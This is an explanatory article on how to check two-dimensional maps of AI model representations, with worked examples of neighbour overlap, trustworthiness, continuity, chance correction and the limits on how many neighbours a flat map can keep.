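# Neighbourhood preservation and relative density as checks on low-dimensional maps of model representations

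## What is a map of a model's representations?

An AI model handles its inputs as vectors, which are lists of numbers. A language model, for instance, computes a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word) it reads, and tokens it processes in similar ways tend to get similar vectors. A collection of these vectors, one for each input, token or other item, is a *representation*. Nobody can see a thousand dimensions, so researchers reduce the vectors to two dimensions, or sometimes three, and plot each one as a dot to make a *map* of the representation.

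On such a map, a tight clump of dots suggests a category, and a long streak suggests something that varies by degrees. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) compares maps to microscopes, because they can reveal things that nobody thought to look for, and these findings then need testing by other means. But reducing the number of dimensions can also create clumps and streaks, or hide them, and the map alone doesn't show when this has happened. Two common checks therefore compare the map with the vectors behind it. One tests whether each dot keeps its neighbours, and the other tests whether crowded regions stay crowded.

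### Kinds of representation

Four kinds of vector appear in maps of AI models. *Activations* are the numbers that one layer of a model outputs while it processes an input, so every token in a text has an activation vector at every layer. A *text embedding* is a single vector that a model produces for a whole passage, and passages on similar subjects get similar vectors. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into many simpler parts, only a few of which are active at a time. Its *feature directions* are the directions in activation space along which each part contributes. A *susceptibility vector* describes a token in its context. For each component of the model, it measures how the model's error on that token varies together with the component's effect on the model's overall error when the model's weights change slightly.

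The vectors being mapped vary widely in size. de Bodt and colleagues mapped 485,900 paragraphs of the Simple English Wikipedia, each represented by a text embedding with 768 coordinates. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) used susceptibility vectors with only 16 coordinates, one for each attention head (a component that carries information between token positions) in a very small language model. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) uses the same kind of vector for 780,000 token sequences.

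### Distances and neighbours

Every map depends on what we choose "near" to mean. *Euclidean distance* is the straight-line distance between two vectors x and y, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their matching coordinates. *Cosine distance* depends only on the angle between the vectors. It equals 1 − (x·y)/(‖x‖‖y‖), where x·y is the sum of the products of matching coordinates and ‖x‖ is the length of x. It is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles.

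Euclidean and cosine distance can give different nearest neighbours. Take the vectors (1, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 1). Under Euclidean distance, the first is 9 away from the second and about 1.4 from the third, so the third is its nearest neighbour. Under cosine distance, the second is its nearest neighbour, at distance 0. If all the vectors have length 1, both distances give the same ranking. The documentation of UMAP, one of the two most popular mapping programs, gives Euclidean distance as the default and lists cosine among many alternatives. The choice is easy to overlook, but it determines which distances between vectors the map represents.

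The *k nearest neighbours* of a point are the k points closest to it under the chosen distance. The relation need not be mutual. If three points lie on a line at positions 0, 2 and 3, the nearest neighbour of the point at 0 is the point at 2, but the nearest neighbour of the point at 2 is the point at 3. An outlier still has k nearest neighbours, even if it is not among the k nearest neighbours of any other point.

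### Projection by PCA

Principal component analysis (PCA) dates from the early twentieth century and is still the simplest way to draw a map. It finds the direction along which the vectors spread out most, then the direction of greatest spread at right angles to that one, and so on. A PCA map plots each vector's position along the first two directions. This projection can shorten distances but never lengthen them, so two vectors are always at least as far apart in Euclidean distance as their dots on the map. Dots that are close together may still stand for vectors that differ greatly in a direction the map leaves out.

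How much a map leaves out depends on the data. The usual measure is variance, the average squared distance from the mean. In the Wikipedia embeddings of de Bodt and colleagues, the first two components held 6.6% of the variance, and the PCA map showed no useful structure. In a dataset of mouse brain cells, two components held 49.1% after preprocessing. The susceptibility vectors of Wang and colleagues had about 95% of their variance along a single direction at the end of training.

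### Why a plane runs out of room

No method can always preserve every distance when it maps points into two dimensions. Three points in a plane can all be the same distance from one another, as the corners of an equilateral triangle. In three dimensions, a fourth point can be added above the middle of the triangle to make a tetrahedron in which all six distances are equal. A plane has no place for that fourth point, so any flat drawing of the tetrahedron makes some pairs look closer than others. If the four points are drawn as a square with sides of length 1, the two diagonals are 1.41 long. If the fourth point is drawn in the middle of the triangle instead, it is 0.58 from each corner, while the corners are 1 apart.

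In d dimensions, at most d + 1 points can all be the same distance from each other, so 11 such points need ten dimensions. De Bodt and colleagues point out that distances between high-dimensional vectors tend to be all similar too. They give this as the reason multidimensional scaling, which tries to reproduce every distance, also produced a blur from the Wikipedia paragraphs.

A two-dimensional map also has too little area, which van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, called the crowding problem. If data vary in ten directions around each point, their *intrinsic dimension* is ten, however many coordinates the vectors have. (By van der Maaten and Hinton's account, this is roughly true of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits.) Doubling the radius multiplies the volume of a ten-dimensional ball by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, but the area of a disc by only 4. So if the data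 are evenly spread and a point has one neighbour within some distance, it has about a thousand within twice that distance, but the map has only four times the area for them. A map that draws the short distances correctly therefore has to place most of the moderately distant points much too far away.

### How t-SNE and UMAP draw a map

The two methods behind most current maps deal with this by focusing on neighbours and not trying to preserve large distances. Van der Maaten and Hinton introduced t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), and McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) introduced UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection). Their published derivations look quite different, but both methods compute a map in the same three steps.

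The first step is to build a neighbour graph, which links each vector to its nearest neighbours in the representation. UMAP uses the k nearest, with k = 15 by default. The original t-SNE used all pairs of points. Modern versions keep three times as many neighbours as a setting called the *perplexity* (Böhm, Berens and Kobak, 2020, *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings*). The usual default perplexity is 30, which gives 90 neighbours.

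The second step rescales distances around each point and turns them into weights on the links. In t-SNE, the weight from point i to point j is exp(−d²/2σᵢ²), where d is the distance between them, divided by the sum of these terms over all the other points so that the weights from i add up to 1. For each point, the program searches for the width σᵢ that gives the weights the perplexity set by the user. Perplexity is 2 to the power H, where H is the entropy of the weights in bits, and it acts as an effective number of neighbours. If a point's weight were spread equally over 30 others, its perplexity would be exactly 30. Reaching the same perplexity takes a smaller width in a crowded region than in a sparse one.

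UMAP uses a different formula for the same purpose. The weight from i to j is exp(−max(0, d − ρᵢ)/σᵢ), where d is the distance from i to j and ρᵢ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour. The nearest neighbour therefore gets weight 1, and UMAP sets σᵢ so that the k weights add up to log₂ k. Topos Institute's *Understanding UMAP* (2024), written for readers without the mathematical background, uses the case k = 4, where the total is 2. Suppose the four neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 2 and 2. The first gets weight 1, and the other three share the remaining 1 equally, getting a third each. If the distances are 10, 20, 20 and 20, the weights are the same, so the graph doesn't show the difference in crowding.

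The weight from i to j may differ from the weight from j to i, so both methods then combine the two weights. t-SNE averages them. UMAP treats them as probabilities a and b and computes a + b − ab, the probability that at least one of two independent links exists.

In the third step, the program places the dots in the plane in some starting arrangement and moves them little by little. Linked dots attract each other, more strongly for heavier links, and all dots repel each other, which keeps the map from shrinking to a point. In t-SNE, these forces come from reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between the link weights and the similarities between dots in the map. The map similarity is proportional to 1/(1 + d²), where d is now the distance between two dots. It falls off much more slowly than the exponential used for the link weights, so moderately distant points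 can be placed far apart in the map without adding much to the mismatch, which relieves the crowding. UMAP's map similarity has nearly the same shape, 1/(1 + a·d²ᵇ). To save time, UMAP computes only some of the repulsions. For each attraction, it pushes the dot away from a few others picked at random, five by default.

UMAP uses its *minimum distance* setting only at this last stage, to choose the numbers a and b so that the similarity curve stays close to 1 up to that distance (0.1 by default) and decays beyond it. The formula removes most of the gain from packing dots any closer but doesn't forbid it, although the documentation describes the setting as literally the smallest distance allowed between dots. McInnes and colleagues regard the setting as essentially aesthetic, which is fair as long as nobody interprets how tightly the dots pack.

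The number of neighbours has deeper effects because it determines what goes into the graph. The UMAP documentation shows this with 800 points scattered at random through a four-dimensional cube, so the data has no clusters. With 2 neighbours, the map breaks up into short chains and isolated dots. With 200, a quarter of the data, the map shows the broad arrangement but no longer always places points beside their closest matches. McInnes and colleagues also warn that low values can make chance patterns from random sampling look like real structure.

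The other differences between the two methods seem to matter surprisingly little. Böhm and colleagues replaced t-SNE's graded weights with yes-or-no links to the 15 nearest neighbours and got an almost identical map of 70,000 handwritten digits. They also found that UMAP's map of the digits resembles a t-SNE map with all attractions multiplied by about four, which gives tighter clusters with more white space between them. Most of a map's appearance depends on which points are neighbours and on the balance between attraction and repulsion. White space between clusters is therefore weak evidence of how far apart they are in the representation.

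### False and missing neighbours

A map can get a point's neighbourhood wrong by including *false neighbours*, which are close to the point in the map but not in the representation, or by leaving out *missing neighbours*, which are close in the representation but not in the map. Pressing a hollow globe flat creates false neighbours, because places in the northern hemisphere land on top of places in the southern. A flat world map with the Atlantic in the middle makes Alaska and eastern Siberia missing neighbours, because it puts them at opposite edges. If the lists of neighbours in the map and in the representation have the same fixed length, every false neighbour pushes a true one off the map's list, so the two errors are equally common. Points can still be misplaced by a much greater distance in one kind of error than in the other.

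The methods do not treat missing and false neighbours alike. Van der Maaten and Hinton note that the mismatch measure in t-SNE's predecessor gives a large penalty for drawing near points far apart (missing neighbours) and only a small one for drawing far points close together (false neighbours). t-SNE keeps the same type of measure but adds a stronger repulsion between dissimilar points that are placed close together.

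No mapping method can avoid some false closeness. Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, considered points scattered at random over a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1. They proved that when there are many points, any map into a bounded part of the plane almost certainly places nearly every dot very close to another dot whose vector is at least 0.2 from its own. Some of these pairs could still be true k-nearest neighbours, because in so many dimensions even a point's nearest neighbour may be more than 0.2 away.

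Li and Mossel also show that when points are exactly equidistant, and too many to stay equidistant in the plane, the best possible map by t-SNE's own measure of mismatch stacks them all on one spot. Real data are rarely so uniform, and real runs usually stop at an arrangement that scores worse than the best possible one. In one of their examples, 1,000 points form ten clusters whose centres are all equally far apart, and t-SNE shows the clusters clearly, while PCA fails to. Because the centres are equidistant, it means nothing which clusters end up side by side on the t-SNE map.

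A reader may want a map to preserve relative density as well as neighbours. In *Dimensionality Reduction Meets Network Science*, Chau, Ren and colleagues (2026) ran UMAP on two clusters with equal numbers of points, one dense and one sparse. The two came out at similar sizes, so the map largely lost the difference in density. *ScaleMAP* (Poorna and Cicerone, 2026) gives each map separate scores for neighbours and for density, and one score cannot be inferred from the other. For example, shrinking a large, well-separated cluster on a map to half its width makes it four times as dense, though every dot keeps its nearest neighbours. Shuffling the dots within an evenly filled patch loses the neighbours without changing the density.

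## How is neighbourhood preservation calculated?

The most direct score is the share of a point's nearest neighbours in the representation that are also among its nearest neighbours on the map. Two other common scores, trustworthiness and continuity, also account for how far the wrong neighbours have moved. All three range from 0 to 1, but the same map can score 0.01 on the first and 0.95 on the other two.

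### Neighbour overlap

Let N(i) be the set of the k nearest neighbours of point i in the representation, and M(i) the set of its k nearest neighbours on the map. The *neighbour overlap* of the point is

o(i) = |N(i) ∩ M(i)| / k,

which is the number of points in both sets divided by k. The average of o(i) over all n points is the overlap of the map. Neither set includes point i itself, since that would give every point a free match.

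Six points are enough to work through the calculation by hand. Points A, B, C, D, E and F sit on the rim of a clock face at 4, 13, 26, 35, 46 and 56 minutes, and this ring is the representation. The map is the same rim cut at 12 o'clock and laid out as a straight strip from 0 to 60, with only one dimension to keep the arithmetic short. A and F are 8 minutes apart on the ring, measured across 12 o'clock, but 52 apart on the strip. With k = 2, the neighbours of each point are as follows, nearest first.

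| Point | Neighbours on the ring | Neighbours on the strip | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | F, B | B, C | 1/2 |
| B | A, C | A, C | 1 |
| C | D, B | D, B | 1 |
| D | C, E | C, E | 1 |
| E | F, D | F, D | 1 |
| F | A, E | E, D | 1/2 |

The strip keeps 10 of the 12 neighbours, so its overlap is 0.83. Cutting the rim separates A from F, so F becomes a missing neighbour of A, and C becomes a false one. Likewise, F loses A and gains D.

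Overlap has many names. Lee and Verleysen (2008), in *Quality assessment of nonlinear dimensionality reduction based on K-ary neighborhoods*, write it as Q_NX(K), and Poorna and Cicerone call it "kNN recall". Han (2026), in *Quantifying local and global fidelity of nonlinear embeddings*, calls it "degree of locality preservation" and notes that this is the same recall engineers use to evaluate vector search. Some versions subtract the overlap expected from a random map.

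The word "recall" comes from the study of search engines. *Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction as Information Retrieval* (Venna and Kaski, 2007) treats reading a map as a search, in which someone picks a dot and looks near it for similar items. *Precision* is the share of a point's neighbours on the map that are also its neighbours in the representation, and *recall* is the share of its neighbours in the representation that are also its neighbours on the map. If both lists of neighbours have k entries, precision and recall both equal the share of entries the lists have in common. They can differ when the lists have different lengths. For example, if a point's ten nearest dots on the map all come from its twenty nearest neighbours in the representation, precision is 1 and recall is 0.5.

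Some researchers instead report the *Jaccard index*, which divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of different points across both lists. If two lists of k points share a fraction o of their points, they contain 2k − ok different points, so J = o/(2 − o). An overlap of 0.6 becomes a Jaccard index of 0.43, so a reader who mistakes the index for the overlap will think the map is much worse than it is. The formula holds for each point but not exactly for averages. On the clock, A and F each have a Jaccard index of 1/3 and the other points have 1, for an average of 0.78. Putting the average overlap into the formula would give 0.71.

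### Trustworthiness and continuity

Overlap has a sharp cut-off at k. Lueks, Mokbel and colleagues object in *How to Evaluate Dimensionality Reduction?* (2011) that a neighbour can drop from first place to k-th without affecting the score, but a drop from k-th to (k + 1)-th counts as an error. A drop from k-th to last counts the same. Venna and Kaski's trustworthiness and continuity measures (2001) keep the cut-off but give larger errors more weight.

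Both scores use ranks. Let r(i, j) be the rank of point j in the representation when we order all the other points by their distance from i, so that the nearest has rank 1 and the farthest has rank n − 1. Let s(i, j) be the matching rank on the map. If two points are equally far away, Lee and Verleysen put them in the order in which they appear in the dataset. Then

trustworthiness = 1 − 2/(nk(2n − 3k − 1)) × Σ (r(i, j) − k), summed over every false neighbour j of every point i,

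continuity = 1 − 2/(nk(2n − 3k − 1)) × Σ (s(i, j) − k), summed over every missing neighbour j of every point i.

The penalty for a false neighbour is the number of places by which it missed the true list. With k = 10, the penalty is 1 for a point that was really the 11th nearest and 4,990 for one that was really the 5,000th nearest. Continuity penalises missing neighbours in the same way, using their ranks on the map.

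The fraction in front of the sum scales the total so that the worst possible map scores 0. In that map, each point's k nearest neighbours are the k points farthest from it in the representation, with ranks from n − k to n − 1. Their penalties run from n − 2k to n − k − 1 and add up to k(2n − 3k − 1)/2. The formula divides by n times this sum, which is the largest possible total. This scaling works only when k is less than half of n, and Lee and Verleysen give a different one for larger k.

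In the clock example, the largest possible total is 6 × (3 + 2) = 30. The two false neighbours, C for A and D for F, both have rank 4 on the ring, two places outside the list, so trustworthiness is 1 − 4/30, or 0.87. The two missing neighbours are F for A and A for F. Each is the farthest point from the other on the strip, with rank 5, three places outside the list, so continuity is 1 − 6/30, or 0.80.

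There are always as many false neighbours as missing ones, so the two scores would be equal without the weights, as Lee and Verleysen note. Any difference between them comes from the size of the errors. Cutting a ring open moves true neighbours to opposite ends, while the points that replace them were already fairly close, so continuity falls more. Squashing the ring flat puts opposite sides on top of each other, which tends to lower trustworthiness more.

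Lee and Verleysen tested this on 1,000 points from the surface of a hollow sphere, using two older mapping methods, Sammon's mapping and curvilinear component analysis. According to de Bodt and colleagues, Sammon's mapping gives priority to distances that are short in the representation, while curvilinear component analysis gives priority to distances that are short on the map. The first tends to crush the sphere and the second tends to tear it. The scores showed these opposite tendencies, and curvilinear component analysis did better overall.

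The trustworthiness scale goes down to 0, but a random map scores about 0.50, so a score of 0.75 is only halfway from random to perfect. On a random map, each neighbour is equally likely to be any of the other n − 1 points. Ranks up to k carry no penalty and the rest carry penalties of 1, 2, 3 and so on, which makes the average penalty (n − k − 1)(n − k)/(2(n − 1)). With 10,000 points and k = 10, that is 4,990. The average on the worst possible map is (2n − 3k − 1)/2, or 9,984.5. The random map gets about half this maximum because its neighbours are, on average, halfway down the ranking, while the worst possible ones are at the bottom. The same argument gives 0.50 for continuity. Kaski, Nikkilä and colleagues (2003), in *Trustworthiness and metrics in visualizing similarity of gene expression*, also got about 0.5 with random neighbourhoods on yeast and mouse data.

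### The co-ranking matrix

Lee and Verleysen showed that overlap, trustworthiness and continuity can all be calculated from one table, the *co-ranking matrix*. Its entry in row a and column b is the number of ordered pairs (i, j) for which j has rank a from i in the representation and rank b on the map. For the clock, the 30 ordered pairs give this table.

| Rank on the ring | Strip rank 1 | Strip rank 2 | Strip rank 3 | Strip rank 4 | Strip rank 5 |
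|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Every row and column adds up to 6 because each of the six points has exactly one neighbour of each rank. If the strip had kept every ranking, all the counts would lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right.

For k = 2, the four cells at the top left count the neighbours that the map keeps. They add up to 10, and dividing by nk = 12 gives an overlap of 0.83. False neighbours are counted in the first two columns, below those four cells. The only nonzero entry there is the 2 in row 4, so there are two false neighbours, and the trustworthiness penalty for each is 4 − 2 = 2. Missing neighbours are counted in the first two rows, to the right of the four cells. The 2 in the last column is there because A and F are each missing from the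 other's neighbours in the map, and the continuity penalty for each is 5 − 2 = 3.

The same table gives the overlap for the other values of k. At k = 3, the nine cells at the top left add up to 12 out of a possible 18, so the overlap falls to 0.67. It returns to 0.83 at k = 4 and must be 1 at k = 5, where each list contains all the other points.

Other scores add up the table differently. The *mean relative rank errors* divide each change of rank by the rank itself, so a move from 1st to 3rd counts for more than one from 101st to 103rd. They also count reshuffling within the list of k neighbours. Lueks and colleagues propose counting entries in a band along the diagonal instead of a square. In their example, each point in a row of evenly spaced points swaps places with the one beside it. No rank changes by more than 4, but the overlap at k = 5 is still below 1. They suggest choosing how large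 a change of rank to tolerate separately from how far down the ranking errors still matter. This seems more sensible than using k for both, although overlap and trustworthiness remain the usual choices.

### Why stretching the distances changes nothing

All these scores depend only on the order of the distances. Doubling or squaring every distance on the map leaves each point's neighbours in the same order, so no score changes. The same is true of any *monotonic* stretch, meaning one that preserves the order of the distances. On the clock, for example, the straight-line distance between two points on the rim increases with the distance along the rim, so both distances give the same table.

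A map can stretch distances by different amounts around different points without changing the neighbour rankings, because each ranking uses only the distances from a single point. Suppose a point in a crowded region has neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3, and a point in a sparse region has neighbours at 10, 20 and 30. A map that draws both sets at distances 1, 2 and 3 preserves both rankings.

Ranks suit t-SNE and UMAP, which are designed to preserve neighbours and which rescale the distances around each point before drawing the map. A score based on raw distances would penalise them for discarding differences in scale that they remove by design. A score based on ranks measures whether they preserved the neighbours. But it can't detect lost differences in spacing, so every neighbour score would be perfect in the example above, even though the map hides a tenfold difference.

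Stretching the picture along one axis can change which points are nearest neighbours, because it doesn't stretch all distances equally. If one dot lies 1 unit to the right of a point and another lies 1.5 units above it, the dot on the right is nearer. When a plotting program doubles the width to fill a rectangular figure, the dot above becomes nearer. Neighbour scores are calculated from the map's coordinates, so a figure should use the same scale on both axes to show the same neighbours.

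### Ten shuffled clusters

An extreme example shows how far overlap and trustworthiness can differ. Suppose 10,000 points form ten clusters of 1,000, so far apart that every point is closer to all 999 others in its cluster than to anything outside it. If the dots on a perfect map of these points are shuffled at random within each cluster, the picture looks exactly the same unless the dots are labelled.

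At k = 10, each point's neighbours on the map are now ten random members of its cluster. Each has a 10 in 999 chance of being one of the point's ten true neighbours, so the expected overlap is 1.0%.

Trustworthiness depends on the average penalty. A random member of the cluster is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 999 in the representation. The first ten ranks have no penalty and the others have penalties from 1 to 989, so the average is (989 × 990)/(2 × 999), or about 490. The worst possible average is still 9,984.5, because it depends on the whole dataset. Trustworthiness is therefore 1 − 490/9,984.5, or 0.951. Continuity has the same expected value, because a true neighbour is equally likely to end up at any rank within the cluster on the map.

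The clusters alone account for this high score. With c clusters of equal size, all much larger than k, the average penalty is about n/(2c) and the worst is about n, so a shuffled map has a trustworthiness of about 1 − 1/(2c). This gives 0.95 for ten clusters, 0.995 for a hundred, and 0.50 for a single cluster, which is the value for a random map.

The overlap, too, depends heavily on k. On the same shuffled map, it is about 50% at k = 500 and 100% at k = 999, where each list is the whole cluster. This map would be fine for identifying which cluster a passage of text belongs to, but almost useless for finding the ten passages most like it.

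Real maps show the same kind of gap, though usually a smaller one. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ibUMAP*, scored UMAP maps of 59 datasets, including images, tables and single-cell measurements, at k = 15. Trustworthiness averaged 0.972 and continuity 0.983, but neighbour overlap averaged only 0.428. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, Poorna and Cicerone found that UMAP kept just 13.3% of each point's 15 nearest neighbours. When the lists were extended to 100, only 0.11% of the points had no true neighbours among their nearest dots, so most of the wrong neighbours presumably came from roughly the right part of the data.

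### Which score the software returns

Standard functions usually compute trustworthiness. The Python library scikit-learn provides it as *sklearn.manifold.trustworthiness*, which defaults to k = 5 and Euclidean distance. In its documentation example, a PCA map of 100 points in three clusters scores 0.92. NVIDIA's *Trustworthiness Score*, a function for graphics processors, also defaults to Euclidean distance. In R, *MappingQuality* returns trustworthiness, continuity, their product and the square root of the product, with k = 10 by default.

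The scikit-learn function can also compute continuity if the user swaps its two inputs, giving the map first and the representation second. This works directly for Euclidean distance. For cosine distance, the user can first scale every vector in the representation to length 1 and keep the Euclidean setting, because the function's distance option applies only to the first input, which is now the map.

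Trustworthiness also takes more computation than overlap. Overlap needs only the two lists of k neighbours, but finding the rank of a false neighbour requires counting how many points in the whole dataset are closer. For the 780,000 vectors in *Towards Spectroscopy*, there are about 300 billion pairs to compare. Averaging over a random sample of points avoids most of this computation and gives a good estimate, as long as the program still ranks each sampled point's neighbours among the full dataset.

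"The map preserves neighbours" may refer to trustworthiness at k = 5 in one paper and overlap at k = 15 in another. The claim has no definite meaning without a named score and k, and the number is hard to interpret without the reference distance.

Even knowing a score's name may not be enough to know how it was calculated. Chicco et al. (2026), in *The advantages of our proposed Saturn coefficient over continuity and trustworthiness*, describe high trustworthiness as a sign that neighbours in the original data remain neighbours on the map, which is what continuity measures. They also report trustworthiness below 0.004 for UMAP maps of four artificial datasets that were already two-dimensional. They interpret such values as a complete loss of local structure, but they judge the maps to be reasonable and so treat the score as misleading. The score itself may not be at fault. A random map would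 score about 0.5, and a score near 0 would require almost completely reversed rankings. Such a reversal is very unlikely, because a clustering program found much the same clusters before and after mapping.

The values look like penalties, meaning 1 minus the usual score. If so, these maps were nearly perfect. Chicco's software uses an R package that includes *ContTrustMeasure* by Brinkmann and Pape (2024), a function that computes both scores. The function's documentation does not state whether high or low values are good. An easy way to check is to score the representation against an exact copy of itself before scoring any map. If the result is 0, the function returns penalties.

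## What counts as a good neighbourhood score?

With 1,001 points, a neighbour overlap of 0.30 is far better than chance at k = 10 and worse than chance at k = 500. To judge a score, we need some idea of the worst and best scores a flat map could get on the same data. The worst is easy to calculate, but the best is usually unknown.

### Correcting for chance

If a map places its dots at random, the k dots nearest to any point are a random choice from the other n − 1. Each of the point's k true neighbours has a k/(n − 1) chance of being among them, so the expected overlap, the fraction of true neighbours that the map keeps, is also k/(n − 1).

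The *chance-corrected overlap* rescales the overlap o so that a random map scores 0 on average and a perfect map scores 1. It is the gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain:

(o − k/(n − 1)) / (1 − k/(n − 1)) = ((n − 1)·o − k) / (n − 1 − k).

With 1,001 points, the chance level is k/1,000. After correction for chance, an overlap of 0.30 at k = 10 becomes (0.30 − 0.01)/(1 − 0.01), or 0.29, while an overlap of 0.60 at k = 500 becomes (0.60 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.20. The correction also lowers the score more at larger k for the clock with six points. Its strip has an overlap of 0.83 at both k = 2 and k = 4, but the chance levels are 0.4 and 0.8, so the corrected scores are 0.72 and 0.17.

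Han tried the formula on 20 random maps of 1,999 handwritten digits and got an average score of −0.0002. A negative score means a map did worse than chance.

Correcting for chance hardly matters when k is a tiny fraction of the number of points. For ten neighbours among the 70,000 digits in MNIST, the chance level is 0.00014. The correction matters more in small datasets. Chen and colleagues used k = 15 on datasets with as few as 150 points, where a random map has an overlap of 0.10.

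A map can still score well above chance without showing any correct structure inside its clusters. The map of ten shuffled clusters has an overlap of 0.50 at k = 500, where the chance level is 0.05, so its corrected score is 0.47. A claim that a map shows structure inside clusters therefore needs a stricter comparison, such as the score of the same map after shuffling the dots within each cluster.

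### Choosing k

The corrected score has existed for years under other names. Lueks and colleagues credit Chen and Buja with the *local continuity meta-criterion*, which subtracts the chance level from the overlap but doesn't divide by the largest possible gain. A random map still scores 0, but a perfect map scores 1 − k/(n − 1), which falls as k grows. With 1,001 points, a perfect map scores 0.99 at k = 10 and 0.50 at k = 500. Dividing the criterion by this maximum gives the corrected score, which the visualization literature writes as R_NX(k).

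Plotting R_NX against k gives a curve whose left end shows whether points keep their closest neighbours. At larger values of k, the curve also reflects the broader layout. Researchers often want to reduce the curve to a single number, and there are several ways to do this.

De Bodt and colleagues use the area under the curve with k on a logarithmic scale, which is an average that weights each k by 1/k. For their 485,859 Wikipedia paragraphs, half the weight falls on values of k up to about 520, or roughly 0.1% of the data, so the area is mostly a local score. Han found that, across 84 maps of twelve datasets, the area had rank correlations of only 0.22 and 0.30 with two established measures of global layout.

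Another approach splits the curve at the k where the local continuity meta-criterion peaks, then averages each side separately. *Unsupervised Functional Data Analysis via Nonlinear Dimension Reduction* (2020) uses this kind of split to get a local and a global score from R_NX. The drawback is that the peak depends on the map, so the "local" scores of two maps can cover different ranges of k.

The best choice of k usually depends on the claim. Someone who uses a map to find the ten passages most like a given one needs the score at k = 10, while someone who claims that a clump of 500 tokens belongs together needs it at k near 500. When nothing known about the data suggests a neighbourhood size, *Consensus dimension reduction via multi-view learning* (2025) recommends checking a wide range of k and looking for settings that do well across it.

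### Why a subsample changes the score

Calculating neighbours for a million points is slow, so some evaluations score a random sample instead, but the same k then covers a much larger neighbourhood. A sample of 5,000 from a million keeps one point in 200, so a point's ten nearest neighbours in the sample come from roughly its 2,000 nearest in the full data. The score at k = 10 on the sample therefore estimates the score at about k = 2,000 on the full map.

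Han reports a corrected score of 0.007 at k = 10 for a PCA map of all 70,000 MNIST digits. PCA maps of random subsets of 5,000 digits averaged 0.040, nearly six times as high.

Using a subsample can even change which map scores higher. Han compared t-SNE on a million text passages with SR-tSNE2, Han's own variant, which is also designed to keep each point's ten nearest neighbours in order. SR-tSNE2 scored 0.056 higher with exact neighbours among all the passages, but t-SNE scored 0.0008 higher on a sample of 5,000.

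The sampling shortcut for trustworthiness is also safe here. De Bodt and colleagues averaged their curve over 1,000 random Wikipedia paragraphs, but searched all 485,859 paragraphs for each one's neighbours. Because each paragraph's overlap lies between 0 and 1, the standard error is at most about 0.016.

Sampling affects scores much less when k is a fixed fraction of the data, because the nearest 30% of a random sample represents the nearest 30% of the full dataset fairly well. In Han's tests, scores averaged over neighbourhoods of 30% to 50% differed by at most 0.01, on average, between samples of 2,000 and 8,000 points.

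Dataset size also complicates comparisons between studies. Fifty neighbours are a third of a dataset of 150 points but 0.005% of a million. A map of a much larger dataset may score lower at k = 10 because the test is finer, even if the map is no worse.

### What a plane can hold

Even the best possible map may score well below 1. One reason is that, if no two dots coincide, a dot in a plane can be among the k nearest neighbours of at most 6k other dots.

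A dot C on a flat map can be among the k nearest neighbours of at most 6k other dots. The proof divides the plane around C into six wedges of 60 degrees, each including only one of its edges. Suppose one wedge contains k + 1 dots that all have C among their k nearest. Let A be the one farthest from C, and let B be any of the others. The angle ACB is less than 60 degrees, so it is not the largest angle in the triangle ABC, and the opposite side, AB, is not the longest. Since CA is at least as long as CB, AB must be shorter than CA. This holds for each of the k choices of B, so k dots are closer to A than C is. C is then not among A's k nearest, which contradicts the assumption. Each wedge therefore contains at most k such dots, and the six wedges together contain at most 6k.

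In a high-dimensional space, one point can be the nearest neighbour of far more points than it can on a flat map. If one point is at the origin and 500 others are each at distance 1 along a different coordinate axis, every outer point is 1 away from the centre and 1.41 away from every other outer point. The centre is therefore the nearest neighbour of all 500. A flat map can preserve this for at most six of them, so its overlap at k = 1 cannot be much above 1%.

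A point that appears in unusually many neighbour lists is a *hub*. *Randomized Near Neighbor Graphs, Giant Components, and Applications in Data Science* (2017) proves that, for any given number of dimensions, a point can appear in at most a constant times k lists of k nearest neighbours. For k = 1, the limit comes from the *kissing number*, the largest number of balls that can touch another ball of the same size without overlapping. The kissing number is 6 in a plane (where the balls are discs) and 12 in three dimensions. *On the Distribution of the Number of Copies of Weakly Connected Digraphs* (2016) cites bounds showing that it grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

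Hubs limit how high the overlap can be, and this limit is easy to calculate for a particular dataset. A point in a flat map can appear in at most 6k neighbour lists, where k is the number of neighbours in each list, so any appearances beyond that are lost. For example, 1,000 points with ten neighbours each make 10,000 list entries. If ten hubs appear in 500 lists each, a flat map can keep at most 60 appearances of each hub, so it loses at least 4,400 entries and its overlap cannot be higher than 0.56.

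Other limits are harder to express as a number. In *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) treated the links between neighbours as a graph. They looked for maps with all linked points within some distance r of each other and all unlinked points at least αr apart, where a smaller α allows more overlap between the two groups. For nearly all graphs on n points, the number of dimensions such a map needs grows in proportion to log n. Graphs in which every point has the same small number of links typically need almost as many.

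This result makes a perfect map unlikely, but it doesn't set a maximum score for a given dataset. "Nearly all graphs" means nearly all random graphs, and the neighbour graphs of real data are not random. Chains, rings and separate fully linked groups fit easily into a few dimensions. The requirement also uses a single distance r everywhere, while neighbour overlap lets the spacing vary across the map.

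De Bodt and colleagues conclude that the best achievable score is typically unknown, so it is often unclear whether a map is good enough. The best score any program has reached on the same data gives a lower bound. On Han's million passages, SR-tSNE2 raised the score at k = 10 from t-SNE's 0.253 to 0.309, so at least that much of t-SNE's shortfall came from the method rather than from the restriction to two dimensions.

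### What current maps score

De Bodt and colleagues, like Han, measured overlap at k = 10 using exact neighbours, mostly with default settings. Both ran t-SNE at perplexity 30 with PCA initialisation. Only Han's figures include the chance correction, but it is always less than 0.003 in these datasets.

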